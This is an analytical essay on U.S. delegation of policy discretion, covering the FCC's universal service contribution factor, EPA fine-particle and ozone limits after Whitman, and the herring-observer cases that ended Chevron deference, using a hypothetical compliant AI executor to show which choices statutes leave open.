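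Ilan Wurman's *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021) finds more evidence of a nondelegation doctrine than Mortenson and Bagley allow. It relies in part on a 1791 debate in which the House rejected a proposal to let the President choose the routes of the post roads. Some members objected that Congress could not hand over that choice. Gorsuch argues that pensions, patents and post roads were not traditionally legislative matters and that embargoes involved foreign affairs, so early laws on these subjects would not justify letting an agency regulate private conduct at home. But if post roads were not legislative business, it is odd that the best-known early objection to delegation concerned them.

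Nicholas Parrillo found an example that does not fit Gorsuch's categories. In 1798 Congress laid a direct tax on houses, land and slaves. Local assessors valued the property, and a federal board in each state could then raise or lower the valuations of whole districts as it thought "just and equitable". The boards used this power freely, and Maryland's doubled the taxable value of every house in Baltimore. The tax was domestic and compulsory, and the boards decided how to distribute its burden.

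Gorsuch replied in *Consumers' Research* that Congress had capped the 1798 tax at $2 million and divided that total among the states. This distinguishes the tax from section 254, since the boards never chose how much to raise. The cap is weaker evidence that the Constitution forbids officials to choose the amount, because Congress must apportion direct taxes among the states by population and would naturally fix a total whether or not a nondelegation rule existed. The early record seems to rule out a strict ban on giving officials discretion over private property, but it contains no clear precedent for an open-ended tax.

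### Handing power to a private company

A separate rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, stops the government from letting private parties govern. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which producers only proposed prices and a federal commission decided. Kagan likened USAC's role to that of the producers in the revised scheme. The FCC appoints USAC's board, approves its budget and reviews its figures. The challengers complained that the FCC merely rubber-stamped those figures, but she held that approval is enough "regardless of how freely given". The standard is formal, so an agency can meet it even if it seldom disagrees with its adviser. The FCC does sometimes disagree with USAC. In June 2026 it cut the projected demand by $125 million, according to Broadband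 Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Hits Record 38.8% in Third Quarter* (2026).

Kagan also rejected the Fifth Circuit's theory that two delegations, each lawful on its own, could be unconstitutional in combination. She reasoned that they do not compound each other because one doctrine concerns agencies exercising legislative power and the other concerns private bodies exercising governmental power. Justice Jackson, concurring, doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine has any basis in the Constitution's text.

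Lower courts disagree about how much government supervision a private regulator needs. Congress authorised a private body to propose and enforce safety and doping rules for horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission's oversight. The Fifth Circuit found the body's enforcement powers unconstitutional because it can investigate, fine and sue without first asking the Commission. The Sixth Circuit upheld them because the Commission can review sanctions and tighten the rules. Petitions asking the Supreme Court to resolve the split were pending in September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026).

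The FCC had won the constitutional challenge, but on October 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that Congress had never authorised USAC and threw out the 38.1 percent factor for the last quarter of 2025, as Legal 500's *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2026) explains. The ruling rests on a general statute on government corporations, not on section 254. That statute lets an agency create a corporation to act as an agency only under a law "specifically authorizing the action". The FCC may still appeal.

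### What the FCC still decides

Kagan accepted that the FCC must strike balances. It may have to choose, for instance, between a larger subsidy and a wider group of recipients. Among other things, it also decides:

- which services are essential. In the 1990s it debated whether to cover touch-tone dialling, and by 2011 it was paying for broadband.
- how large each subsidy is, and which programmes have spending caps.
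- whether to charge companies other than ordinary carriers, which it may do "if the public interest so requires". It has added providers of internet-based calling, but it does not charge carriers on their broadband revenue.
- which extra services to buy for schools, libraries and health care providers, under the two provisions that the Court left aside.

A compliant AI executor told to set the Fund's size could learn from the statutory text whom to help, what conditions a service must meet, and that it must raise neither more nor less than the programmes cost. If it also had the eligibility rules and subsidy formulas, only forecasting and division would remain. USAC already works under much the same terms, since FCC rules forbid it to make policy and require it to ask the FCC when the Act or the rules are unclear.

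Without those rules and formulas, the executor could not work out the Fund's size. If seven million households qualified for Lifeline, a discount of $9.25 a month would cost $777 million a year, and a discount of $15 would cost $1.26 billion. Both sums are "sufficient", because each exactly covers the programme it pays for. Kagan suggested in a footnote that the FCC could not raise contributions so high that carriers' other customers lost affordable service. Neither she nor Congress put a figure on that limit.

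An executor that left the rules unchanged would still be making a choice. The factor was 37 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Neenan (2026) reports in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* that USAC has proposed about 48 percent for that quarter, mainly because the revenue base keeps shrinking while spending stays roughly flat. A group of lawmakers is considering whether to charge other industries but had not decided by late November. In the meantime, section 254 allows an executor either to let the charge on callers rise or to cut the subsidies.

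## Air-quality limits: choosing a number the statute does not contain

Congress told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount for telephone subsidies. In the Clean Air Act, it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) an equally open instruction about pollution, which the EPA has to turn into a nationwide concentration limit. The EPA has changed the limits many times, although the key words of the instruction have not changed since 1970.

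### What section 109 settles

The EPA first lists a pollutant and publishes "air quality criteria", a review of what the pollutant does to people at different concentrations. Section 109 of the Clean Air Act then requires it to set a national limit, called a primary standard. The limit must be "requisite to protect the public health" in "the judgment of the Administrator", the EPA's head, and must allow "an adequate margin of safety". Six pollutants have such limits. Ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across, have led to the most litigation over this wording.

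Congress decided more than the vague wording suggests. The limit must be based on current science and on health. At least every five years, the Administrator must review the limits thoroughly and revise them as appropriate. An independent panel, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, recommends changes, and an Administrator who departs from its advice in any important respect must explain why. States then plan how to meet the limit, and areas that miss it face stricter permit requirements. In November 2026 a court order put the Milwaukee area back in the "serious" category for ozone. According to National Law Review's *Expansion and Development in Southeast Wisconsin Will Once Again Be Limited* (2026), that halved the yearly emissions at which a factory counts as a major source, from 100 tons to 50.

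The Administrator has to choose the number, the period for averaging the readings, and the method for deciding whether an area has passed. The averaging period and the method can matter as much as the number. The EPA's first limit, in 1971, allowed 80 parts per billion (ppb) of ozone and related gases over one hour. In 1979 the EPA raised it to 120 ppb, for ozone alone. In 1997 it went back to 80 ppb but averaged the readings over eight hours, so the limit was different from the one set in 1971.

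### The limits and the advice

The table lists the main decisions since 1997, when the EPA first set a limit for fine particles. The ozone figures are eight-hour averages in ppb, and the particle figures are annual averages in micrograms per cubic metre.

| Pollutant and year | What the advisers recommended | What the Administrator chose |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1997 | No single figure; no "bright line" between the options, which ran from 70 to 90 | 80 |
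| Ozone, 2008 | 60 to 70 | 75 |
| Ozone, 2015 | 60 to 70, with a warning that 70 left little margin | 70 |
| Ozone, 2020 | Most would keep 70 | 70 |
| Fine particles, 1997 | A new limit, but no agreed range | 15 |
| Fine particles, 2006 | 13 to 14 | 15 |
| Fine particles, 2013 | 11 to 13 | 12 |
| Fine particles, 2020 | Split between keeping 12 and lowering it | 12 |
| Fine particles, 2024 | Majority 8 to 10, minority 10 to 11 | 9 |

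In 2006 and 2008, EPA Administrators set limits above the range their advisers recommended. In 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, sent back the 2006 particle limit of 15 because the EPA had not adequately explained how that level protected children and other vulnerable people. In 2013 the court upheld the 2008 ozone limit of 75 because the advisers had not made clear how much of their recommendation was science and how much was policy, and the Administrator could disagree with them about policy.

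Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) cites the law firm's earlier view that agreement with the advisers is both necessary and sufficient for a limit to survive in court. The 2013 ruling shows that agreement isn't strictly necessary, but it plainly helps, so each administration has a reason to choose the advisers. The first Trump administration replaced the EPA's outside advisers wholesale, the Biden administration did the same in 2021, and in 2026 the EPA was again reconstituting the air panel.

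Presidents have also intervened directly. In 2011 the EPA was about to lower the ozone limit when President Obama asked it to withdraw the draft, citing the burden of regulation on a recovering economy. In June 2023 most of the EPA's advisers recommended a limit of 55 to 60 ppb. The EPA responded by starting a new review that August, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*, and the limit is still 70 ppb.

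### Why the evidence does not contain a limit

The Supreme Court, relying on the EPA's science, has described ozone and particles as "nonthreshold" pollutants, which do some harm at any concentration above zero. Some other poisons have a threshold, a dose below which nobody is harmed. If fine particles had a threshold at 10 micrograms, scientists could in principle find it, and the Administrator would only have to decide how far below it to set the limit for safety.

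As an example with invented figures, suppose 20 million people breathe air exactly at the legal limit, and each microgram of fine particles per cubic metre causes four extra deaths a year per million people.

| Limit | Deaths per million people | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 | 960 |
| 10 | 40 | 800 |
| 9 | 36 | 720 |
| 8 | 32 | 640 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every microgram removed saves 80 lives a year, whether the limit goes from 12 to 11 or from 2 to 1, so the table doesn't show which level "protects the public health". Two people who agree on every scientific fact could still disagree about whether to accept 720 deaths a year at a limit of 9 or 640 at a limit of 8.

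A limit of zero is unrealistic because wildfires and dust would put particles in the air even if every factory closed. The Supreme Court has also read "requisite" to mean neither lower nor higher than necessary, so the Act forbids a limit that is too strict as well as one that is too lax.

Unlike the invented table, real evidence becomes less certain as concentrations fall, because fewer studies cover very clean air. That uncertainty gives the Administrator a reason to stop lowering the limit at some point, and it allows the advisers to recommend a range. But deciding how much doubt should stop a regulator from acting also takes judgment. The EPA estimated that lowering the limit from 12 to 9 would prevent 4,500 premature deaths in 2032, a figure that a supporter of the stricter limit cites in Orlando Advocate's *Court Upholds Life-Saving National Soot Air Quality Standard*. If harm continues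 below 9, a lower limit would prevent more deaths.

### Whitman v. American Trucking

Trucking companies, other businesses and several states challenged the 1997 limits, and in 1999 the D.C. Circuit ruled for them, two to one. The majority accepted that the EPA had considered sensible factors, such as how severe and certain the effects were and how many people they affected. But it found that the EPA had no criterion for how much harm was too much. The agency could explain why 80 ppb of ozone was safer than 90, but by the same reasoning 70 was safer than 80, and so on down to zero. The court held that section 109, as the EPA read it, unconstitutionally delegated legislative power.

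The court left the statute in place and asked the EPA to find its own limiting principle. It suggested that the agency could devise a common unit of harm, combining the number of people affected with the severity and probability of the effect, and state how many units were tolerable. The idea had some appeal because a stated principle would make the agency treat similar risks alike and give judges something to check.

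The Supreme Court reversed in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Scalia's opinion called the lower court's remedy "internally contradictory". If Congress has given an agency too much power, the agency cannot fix the problem by using only part of it, because choosing which part to use is itself an exercise of the power Congress should not have given. The statute must therefore satisfy the intelligible-principle test by its own words, whatever the agency does next.

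Scalia held that telling the EPA to set limits "requisite" to protect public health gives it an intelligible principle to follow. The standard resembled others that the Court had already upheld, including one that let the Attorney General restrict a drug temporarily when "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". Even for rules that affect the whole economy, Congress need not say how much of a harm is too much. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the Court should admit that the EPA was exercising legislative power, lawfully delegated. Justice Thomas doubted that the intelligible-principle test is faithful to the Constitution. None of the justices claimed that the statute itself determined the limit.

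The Court also held that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets a limit. Section 109 mentions health but not cost, while other parts of the Act mention cost expressly. Industry groups argued that the words "requisite" or "adequate margin" implicitly allowed the EPA to consider cost, and Scalia answered that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". States can consider costs later, when they decide which sources to control and how fast.

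That holding narrowed the EPA's discretion but made the remaining choice harder to explain. A regulator who could weigh costs could stop at the point where removing another microgram costs more than the lives saved are thought to be worth. In the invented example, each step saves the same 80 lives but would probably cost more than the one before. A regulator who cannot consider cost has no such stopping point. In a concurrence, Justice Breyer agreed that the EPA could not consider cost, but wrote that the Act does not require it to remove every risk at any economic cost, and that what counts as protecting health depends partly on the risks people ordinarily tolerate. That is sensible, but ordinary tolerance of risk is no easier to turn into a number than "requisite" is.

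The case then went back to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld both 1997 limits in 2002 without requiring the EPA to adopt the limiting principle. It held that the EPA did not have to state how much risk it considered acceptable each time it set a limit, because such a requirement would keep it from acting against a pollutant until it understood every risk. In 2003 the EPA kept the ozone limit after considering, as the 1999 ruling had required, whether ground-level ozone protects people by blocking ultraviolet light.

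### The fine-particle limit of 2024

The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) describes how two Administrators, four years apart, chose different limits for fine particles. Both relied on studies that compare illness or death among people exposed to different amounts of pollution. Each study reports the average concentration to which the people it covers were exposed, and the evidence is usually strongest near that average because much of the data lies there.

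In December 2020 the Administrator in the first Trump administration took the mean of the average pollution levels reported in the studies. The result, 13.5, was above the existing limit of 12, and he kept that limit, stressing the uncertainties in the research. In 2024 President Biden's Administrator instead used the lowest average in the key American studies, 9.3, and set the limit "somewhat below" it, at 9. He also gave weight to studies that estimate exposure by combining monitors with computer models, which he regarded as a scientific advance.

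New studies had also appeared, and all the advisers now agreed that 12 was too high. Only two of them had sat on the earlier panel, and one of the two had previously supported 12. That adviser's change of mind is some evidence that the new research mattered, not only the change of President. But the new research did not settle the number, since the panel still disagreed about how far to lower it.

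Industry groups argued that the EPA's own analysis supported a limit of 10. The EPA had found that a limit up to 15 to 18 percent above the study averages would generally keep people's exposure below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. For a study average of 9.3, that gives 10.7 to 11.0. The limit can be higher than the average because an area has to meet it at its dirtiest monitor, so most residents breathe cleaner air than the limit allows. The Administrator replied that he also wanted to protect the people who live near that monitor.

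The court accepted his answer. Senior Judge Ginsburg, writing for a unanimous panel, said that this did not make 9 "the only permissible judgment" on the evidence. Because Congress had left the limit to the Administrator's judgment, the court applied arbitrary-and-capricious review and found his reasons adequate. Ginsburg had joined the 1999 opinion requiring a limiting principle, but here he wrote that *Whitman* resolved the challengers' constitutional argument against them.

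By then the EPA had changed sides. After President Trump returned to office in 2025, it asked the court to pause the case while it reconsidered the limit. In August the EPA (2025) told the court that it expected to propose a new rule in the autumn and aimed to finish by February 2026. In November it asked the court to throw out the 2024 limit instead. In the motion, which the lawyer Walter Wright quotes, the EPA "confesses error" and urges the court to act before the agency's deadline for deciding which areas meet the limit. The EPA's advisers had unanimously said that a limit of 12 was not safe, but if the motion had succeeded, the limit would have returned to 12 without the EPA having to explain why it was.

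The motion rested on two legal arguments. The first was that the EPA may revise a limit ahead of the five-year schedule only after a "thorough review", which it had not carried out. The court decided this question of interpretation itself, as *Loper Bright* requires. It noted that Congress had used "thorough" for the five-year reviews but left it out of the next sentence, which allows earlier ones. The second argument was that the EPA should have considered cost before deciding to reopen the limit. The challengers relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision about mercury from power plants, but the court replied that the Supreme Court had distinguished section 109 in that decision. It would make little sense to bar the EPA from considering cost when it chooses a number but require it to consider cost when deciding whether to choose a new one.

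Both arguments are now before the Supreme Court. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, which 25 states support, objects that early revisions without a thorough review give too much weight to "changing policy views". That objection has some merit, given the events of 2020 to 2025. But the ruling may also help the present EPA by giving it more latitude to reopen limits early, as the law firm Bracewell (2026) points out. The EPA could try to raise the limit that way, provided it had scientific reasons to give. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the Court to rule that the EPA must consider cost when deciding whether to revise early, which goes further than the states' position.

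Meanwhile, the limit of 9 is in force. On July 17, 2026, a federal court in California ordered the EPA to decide by February 6, 2027, which areas meet it. The EPA is appealing (Lotshaw, 2026, *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance*). It still wrote to the states on October 2 to start the process, but said it did not think the limit should be implemented (Jones, 2026, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*). As of mid-November, the Supreme Court had not said whether it would hear the case. Whether some places close to 9 meet the limit may depend on how the EPA treats readings from a common type of monitor that reportedly reads too high.

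### What a compliant AI would have to settle

Suppose the EPA asked a compliant AI executor to set the fine-particle limit, and gave it the statute, the court decisions and every study. It would know to ignore cost and to explain itself. Using the invented figures, and treating a limit as acceptable if it causes no more than 40 deaths a year per million people, it could divide 40 by four and get a limit of 10. To do that it would already have made several choices, each of which can move the answer:

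- *Acceptable risk.* Neither the statute nor any court has set the figure at 40. If the executor accepted only 20 deaths per million, the limit would be 5.
- *Whom to protect.* If people with heart disease are twice as sensitive, protecting them to the same degree gives a limit of 5. The EPA has to consider sensitive groups, but the Senate committee that reported the 1970 Act did not expect it to protect the single most sensitive person. Somebody has to decide which groups count.
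- *How much margin.* Taking a fifth off the original answer for safety gives 8. Congress required an "adequate" margin and did not define it.
- *Disputed studies.* If a contested study puts the harm at five deaths per microgram instead of four, and the executor believes it, the limit is again 8.

An executor that made all of the last three adjustments, and still accepted 40 deaths per million, would arrive at 3.2, while one that made none of them would stay at 10, though both would have obeyed the same instruction. A court would probably reject a limit that ignored sensitive people or allowed no margin at all, so it might not uphold 10 without some adjustment. But judges would uphold any of the many numbers in between that came with adequate reasons.

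More data would help with the disputed studies and with measuring how sensitive different groups are, but not with deciding what risk is acceptable or how large the margin should be. Even an executor that knew exactly how many people would die at each limit would need to be told how many deaths are acceptable.

### Could it follow a fixed formula?

One reply is that the executor does not have to exercise judgment if it adopts a formula and sticks to it. It could always set the limit just below the lowest average in the key studies, a method that the D.C. Circuit has upheld several times. People could then predict the result, and the limit would no longer depend on who had won the last election.

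But the 2020 and 2024 decisions each used something close to a formula, one starting from 13.5 and the other from 9.3. A third formula could be drawn from the EPA's finding about exposure, and it gave about 11. Section 109 mentions none of them, and the D.C. Circuit has never ruled on the 2020 method because the challenge to that decision has been on hold for more than five years. An executor that picked one of these formulas would be choosing the level of protection, for that year and for later ones. Scalia's objection to the limiting principle, that an agency's self-restraint cannot rescue an invalid statute, applies here with a small change. Section 109 is valid, so the EPA may lawfully adopt a formula, but the choice of formula is still the agency's own.

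A formula can also stop serving the purpose it was adopted for. As the air gets cleaner, the people in health studies breathe cleaner air, and the study averages fall. The national average concentration of fine particles fell from 13.5 to 7.6 micrograms per cubic meter in the first two decades of this century. A rule tied to the lowest study average would therefore tend to produce ever lower limits, even if scientists learned nothing new about how dangerous particles are. Some people would welcome that and others would call it a mistake, and the executor would need a view about acceptable risk to decide whether to keep the formula.

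The Administrator could remove much of the difficulty by choosing the formula and ordering the executor to apply it. The executor would still have to decide which studies are "key" and whether to count those that estimate exposure with computer models.

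## Fishing monitors and the end of Chevron deference

Section 109 of the Clean Air Act leaves the air-quality limit to the Administrator's judgment, so Congress clearly gave the EPA a choice. In other disputes, the statute doesn't mention the point at issue, and the parties disagree about whether the agency has any choice. From 1984 to 2024, federal courts usually resolved such disputes in the agency's favour, under a rule called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended the rule in two cases about who pays for observers on herring boats.

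### The cost of an observer

Until 1976, foreign vessels dominated the fishing grounds off the American coast, where international waters began only 12 nautical miles out. Congress then passed the Magnuson-Stevens Act, which, as later amended, gave the United States control of the fish out to about 200 miles. Coastal states, the industry and the federal government all have seats on eight regional councils, which write management plans. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), part of the Commerce Department, approves the plans and issues them as regulations.

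A plan may require boats to carry observers, who collect data on the catch. The Act requires three groups to pay for them: foreign vessels, vessels in certain quota programmes, and vessels in the North Pacific, where many of the largest fishing companies work. For the quota programmes and the North Pacific, Congress capped the fees at 2 or 3 percent of the value of the catch. The Act has no comparable provision for the Atlantic herring fleet.

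For a time NMFS paid for all the observers that the herring plan required. In 2013 the New England council proposed charging the fishermen if federal money ran out, and NMFS approved the change in a 2020 rule. The rule aimed to put observers on half of all herring trips by boats with certain permits. If government-paid observers covered 10 percent of trips, the boats would pay for another 40 percent (*Relentless, Inc. v. United States Dep't of Commerce*, 1st Cir. 2023). NMFS estimated that an observer would cost up to $710 a day and cut an owner's annual returns by up to 20 percent.

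Two groups of small companies sued, one led by Loper Bright Enterprises and the other by Relentless Inc. The Relentless group owns two boats that freeze fish on board and stay at sea for 10 to 14 days. At $710 a day, an observer on a 12-day trip would cost the group $8,520. Its boats fish for several species at once, so it could owe that sum for a trip that landed no herring.

The fishermen argued that Congress had expressly made boats pay for observers three times, twice with a cap, so it would be odd if NMFS already had a general power to charge every boat without one. The First Circuit answered that businesses normally bear the cost of complying with regulation, which it called a "default norm". It also relied on a clause that lets the government penalise owners who have not paid for required observers, though that clause could refer only to the three groups that Congress named. In the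 Loper Bright case, two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit found the Act not wholly clear and accepted NMFS's reading as reasonable. The third, Judge Walker, thought Congress had plainly denied NMFS the power, because it expressly provided for other groups and said nothing about herring.

### Chevron's two steps

Both courts were applying *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). Congress had amended the Clean Air Act to make states require a permit for building or modifying a "stationary source" of pollution, but had not settled whether a source was each polluting machine or the whole plant. The EPA let states treat a plant as if it were under one bubble and count only its total emissions. A factory that replaced a boiler emitting 60 tons a year with another emitting the same amount would then not need a permit, because the plant's emissions would not have risen. If each machine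 were a source, the new boiler would need one.

The Supreme Court upheld the bubble and set out a method for all such disputes. At step one, the judge used the ordinary tools of interpretation to see whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, the judge applied that answer regardless of the agency's view. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge moved to step two and had to accept any "permissible" reading the agency offered, even if the judge would have read the law differently. The EPA had changed its reading of "source" over the years, and the Court did not hold that against it.

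Under this method, an interpretive question could become a matter of policy discretion. Treating each machine as a source means cleaner air, while treating the whole plant as one source makes it easier for industry to expand. Once a court had found the phrase ambiguous, the EPA could choose between these readings for policy reasons, much as it chooses a limit for ozone. The Court later justified this by presuming that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute an agency administers, it wants the agency to have whatever discretion the ambiguity allows.

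The Court then spent decades narrowing the rule. In 2001 it largely confined deference to readings that agencies had adopted through notice and comment or formal adjudication. It later excluded questions of great economic and political significance, an idea that also underlies the major questions doctrine. The Court last deferred to an agency under *Chevron* in 2016, but lower courts kept applying it because they have to follow the Supreme Court's precedents until it overrules them.

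### The best reading

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, with Chief Justice Roberts writing for six Justices. The Court had agreed to hear only the question of deference, so it did not decide who must pay the observers.

His main argument came from section 706 of the APA, which prescribes deferential review for an agency's policy choices and findings of fact but not for questions of law. He inferred that Congress wanted judges to answer legal questions independently.

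Chief Justice Roberts also rejected *Chevron*'s presumption that Congress, when it leaves a statute ambiguous, wants the agency to resolve the ambiguity. Congress may simply not have foreseen the question, or may have been unable to answer it. Judges routinely interpret ambiguous statutes in cases that involve no agency, and an agency's presence does not change what the words mean. Roberts concluded that a statute always has a single best reading, and "if it is not the best, it is not permissible."

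He added that judges had never agreed on how unclear a statute must be to count as ambiguous. Some saw ambiguity everywhere and others almost never saw it, so similar cases came out differently.

The history is less clear-cut than Roberts's account of it. In the 1940s, shortly before Congress passed the APA, the Court deferred to one agency's conclusion that a coal-burning railroad was not a coal "producer" and to another's that newsboys were "employees". Roberts said these decisions concerned how a term applied to particular facts, and pointed out that the Court had not been consistent even in such cases. He also cited the Justice Department's 1947 view that the APA merely restated existing law. That view supports him only if he described the existing law correctly, and the dissenters counted the railroad and newsboy cases as part of that law.

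Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a court may still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute, depending on how thoroughly the agency considered it, how sound its reasoning is, and whether it has been consistent. Roberts thought a reading especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. This weight is now usually called Skidmore respect, and it never obliges a judge to agree.

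Justice Thomas joined the opinion but went further, arguing that binding deference violates the Constitution even if a statute requires it, because it gives judicial power to the executive. In his view, Congress could not restore *Chevron* by amending the APA.

### Delegations that survive

Overruling *Chevron* did not end policy discretion. The best reading of a statute may be that Congress authorised the agency to choose. Roberts gave three ways in which Congress does this:

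- *Power to define a term.* The Fair Labor Standards Act exempts certain companions for elderly and infirm people from its wage rules, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary" of Labor. Congress created the exemption and told the Secretary to settle whom it covers.
- *Power to fill up the details.* The phrase comes from an 1825 case about Congress letting federal courts vary the procedures for enforcing their judgments, the only authority that Roberts cited for it. In the fishing statute, a plausible example is the power to reserve "a portion" of the allowable catch for scientific research, since somebody has to decide how large a portion.
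- *Flexible words.* Congress told the EPA to regulate power plants' emissions of certain hazardous pollutants if the Administrator finds it "appropriate and necessary". Words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" leave room for different answers.

In each situation the judge decides how far the agency's power extends, then uses arbitrary-and-capricious review to check that the agency reasoned properly within that power. Even flexible words limit an agency's discretion. In 2015, for example, the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not treat cost as irrelevant when deciding whether regulating power plants was "appropriate".

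By this account, most of the discretion described so far is safe. The FCC's mandate to serve the public interest and the EPA's instruction to protect public health both rest on flexible words. In its 2026 ruling on fine particles, the D.C. Circuit interpreted the Clean Air Act for itself and deferred to the EPA Administrator on the numerical limit.

### The squirrels and the canyon

Justice Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson. (Jackson took no part in Loper Bright and joined only in Relentless.) Kagan argued that Congress often hasn't chosen a meaning for a judge to find. Her examples include the Endangered Species Act, which protects any "distinct" population of a vertebrate species but does not define "distinct". The western gray squirrels of Washington State live apart from the others but do not differ much from them genetically. Medicare adjusts hospital payments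 for wages in the "geographic area", which could be a city, a county or a metropolitan area. Congress also ordered two agencies to provide for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon, which left someone to decide how many sightseeing flights that allows.

She thought Congress would rather have an agency answer such questions. The Fish and Wildlife Service has biologists and has already decided which grayling and eagles count as distinct. Medicare's administrators can estimate what each definition of "area" would cost and consult the hospitals. When the answer depends on a trade-off between tourism and silence, the agency is accountable to voters through the President, and judges are not. On her account, *Chevron* was one of many default rules that courts use when Congress has not specified something, and Congress could always override it.

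Roberts replied that resolving an ambiguity is legal work and does not become policymaking just because an agency is involved. Judges handle technical statutes with help from the parties and from the agency, whose interpretation gets weight under Skidmore to the extent that it is persuasive.

Kagan and Roberts disagree about whether the tools of interpretation can always settle what a statute means. Kagan is surely right that no dictionary or committee report gives the number of flights that would leave a canyon naturally quiet. But Roberts's exception for flexible words may cover that example, since "substantial" works much like "reasonable", and the agency would then still choose the number. "Geographic area" is harder to fit within the exception. A judge who concludes that it is an ordinary term has to pick the county or the metropolitan area, and some hospitals will gain money while others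 lose it. If Kagan is right that Congress had no view, Loper Bright has moved that policy choice from the agency to a judge, who has to justify it as a reading of the words.

### Rulings from the Chevron years

Courts decided thousands of cases under *Chevron*. Roberts wrote that the holdings in those cases that "specific agency actions are lawful," including the approval of the EPA's bubble, remain binding precedents. To overrule one, a court would need a special justification beyond the earlier judges' reliance on *Chevron*.

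In the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), Ryan Mulvey, a lawyer named on the Loper Bright fishermen's briefs, lists the open questions about how far this protection reaches. Courts disagree about whether it covers only the regulation that an earlier court upheld or also the agency's reading of the statute behind it, and about whether it extends to appeals court rulings.

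Another problem is that a court at step two held only that a reading was permissible, not that it was the best. The Endangered Species Act forbids harming protected animals, and in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995) the Supreme Court upheld a regulation under which destroying habitat can count as harm. In a recent rule that Mulvey mentions, the Trump administration argues that the 1995 decision left room for other readings. Such a claim would have been normal under *Chevron*. Under *Loper Bright*, "harm" should have one meaning, so if the administration's new reading is the best one, the old regulation was lawful only because a court once said it was. The same problem would arise if the EPA went back to treating each machine as a source, because the Supreme Court protected the bubble without deciding whether the agency was ever allowed to choose the alternative.

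### The herring rule on remand

The Supreme Court sent both fishing cases back. In *Relentless Inc. v. US Department of Commerce* (2024), the First Circuit recalled its 2023 mandate, the order that puts a ruling into effect, and the case returned to the federal trial court in Rhode Island. On July 15, 2025, Judge Smith upheld the rule again, this time without Chevron deference.

The judge upheld the rule on two grounds, the first being the provision that lets a plan require observers, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rhode Island Judge Rules Against Fishermen in Companion Case to Loper Bright* (2025). He also held that Congress "explicitly delegated discretionary authority" to NMFS to issue rules that it considers "necessary and appropriate", as Bloomberg Law's *Fishermen's Case That Overturned Chevron Sees Agency Rule Upheld* (2025) reported. The fishermen had persuaded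 the Supreme Court to end Chevron deference, but the judge still upheld the rule they challenged, partly because of flexible wording that was already in the statute.

The companies appealed. Their lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a group that litigates against administrative agencies, argue that Judge Smith took the "default norm" from the First Circuit's earlier ruling and that no such norm exists. The group also claims in *NCLA Asks First Circuit to Reel in Rule Requiring Fishermen to Pay* (2026) that the daily charge can exceed a boat's profit from a day's catch. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026), a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the companies.

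The fishermen have a good textual argument. If NMFS may charge the herring fleet whatever it finds appropriate, Congress gave small companies less protection than the large ones in the North Pacific, which it seems unlikely to have intended. But a plan can also require boats to use particular gear, and nobody expects the government to pay for that. The outcome may depend on whether judges see an observer as required equipment or as a government inspector.

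If a compliant AI ran the herring programme, it could follow a final judgment on whether the boats can be charged, but it would still have to choose how many trips to observe. If the fleet makes 200 trips a year (an invented figure) and the government pays for observers on 20, a 50 percent target would leave the boats to pay for 80, a 30 percent target would leave 40, and full coverage would leave 180. The Act allows observers to collect "necessary" data without specifying how much is enough, and neither side's reading of the payment provisions would settle that. Under NMFS's rule, the council was to review the target after two years, so even the agency treated 50 percent as provisional.

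### Counting the cases since 2024

In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, Goodwin and Holm (2026) examined 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after Loper Bright. They counted a win for the agency whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason. These are the most detailed counts so far, but Goodwin and Holm write as advocates. They published the report through the Center for Progressive Reform and included advice on how to argue such cases, and Goodwin has called Loper Bright "anti-democratic".

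| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an earlier ruling made under *Chevron* | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Found the statute clear | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Found that the statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| Worked out the best reading of an unclear statute | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

(Goodwin and Holm print 19 percent for the cases in which the court found the statute clear, but four wins out of 19 is 21 percent.)

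Mulvey, replying for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, also an advocate, objects that they treat ambiguity as a preliminary test, though Loper Bright has no such step. He is right about the opinion. A judge who finds a statute clear and a judge who works out the best reading of an unclear one are both deciding what the words mean. Agencies won 31 of the 68 cases in those two groups combined, or 46 percent. They won 89 percent when the court concluded that Congress had left the matter to them.

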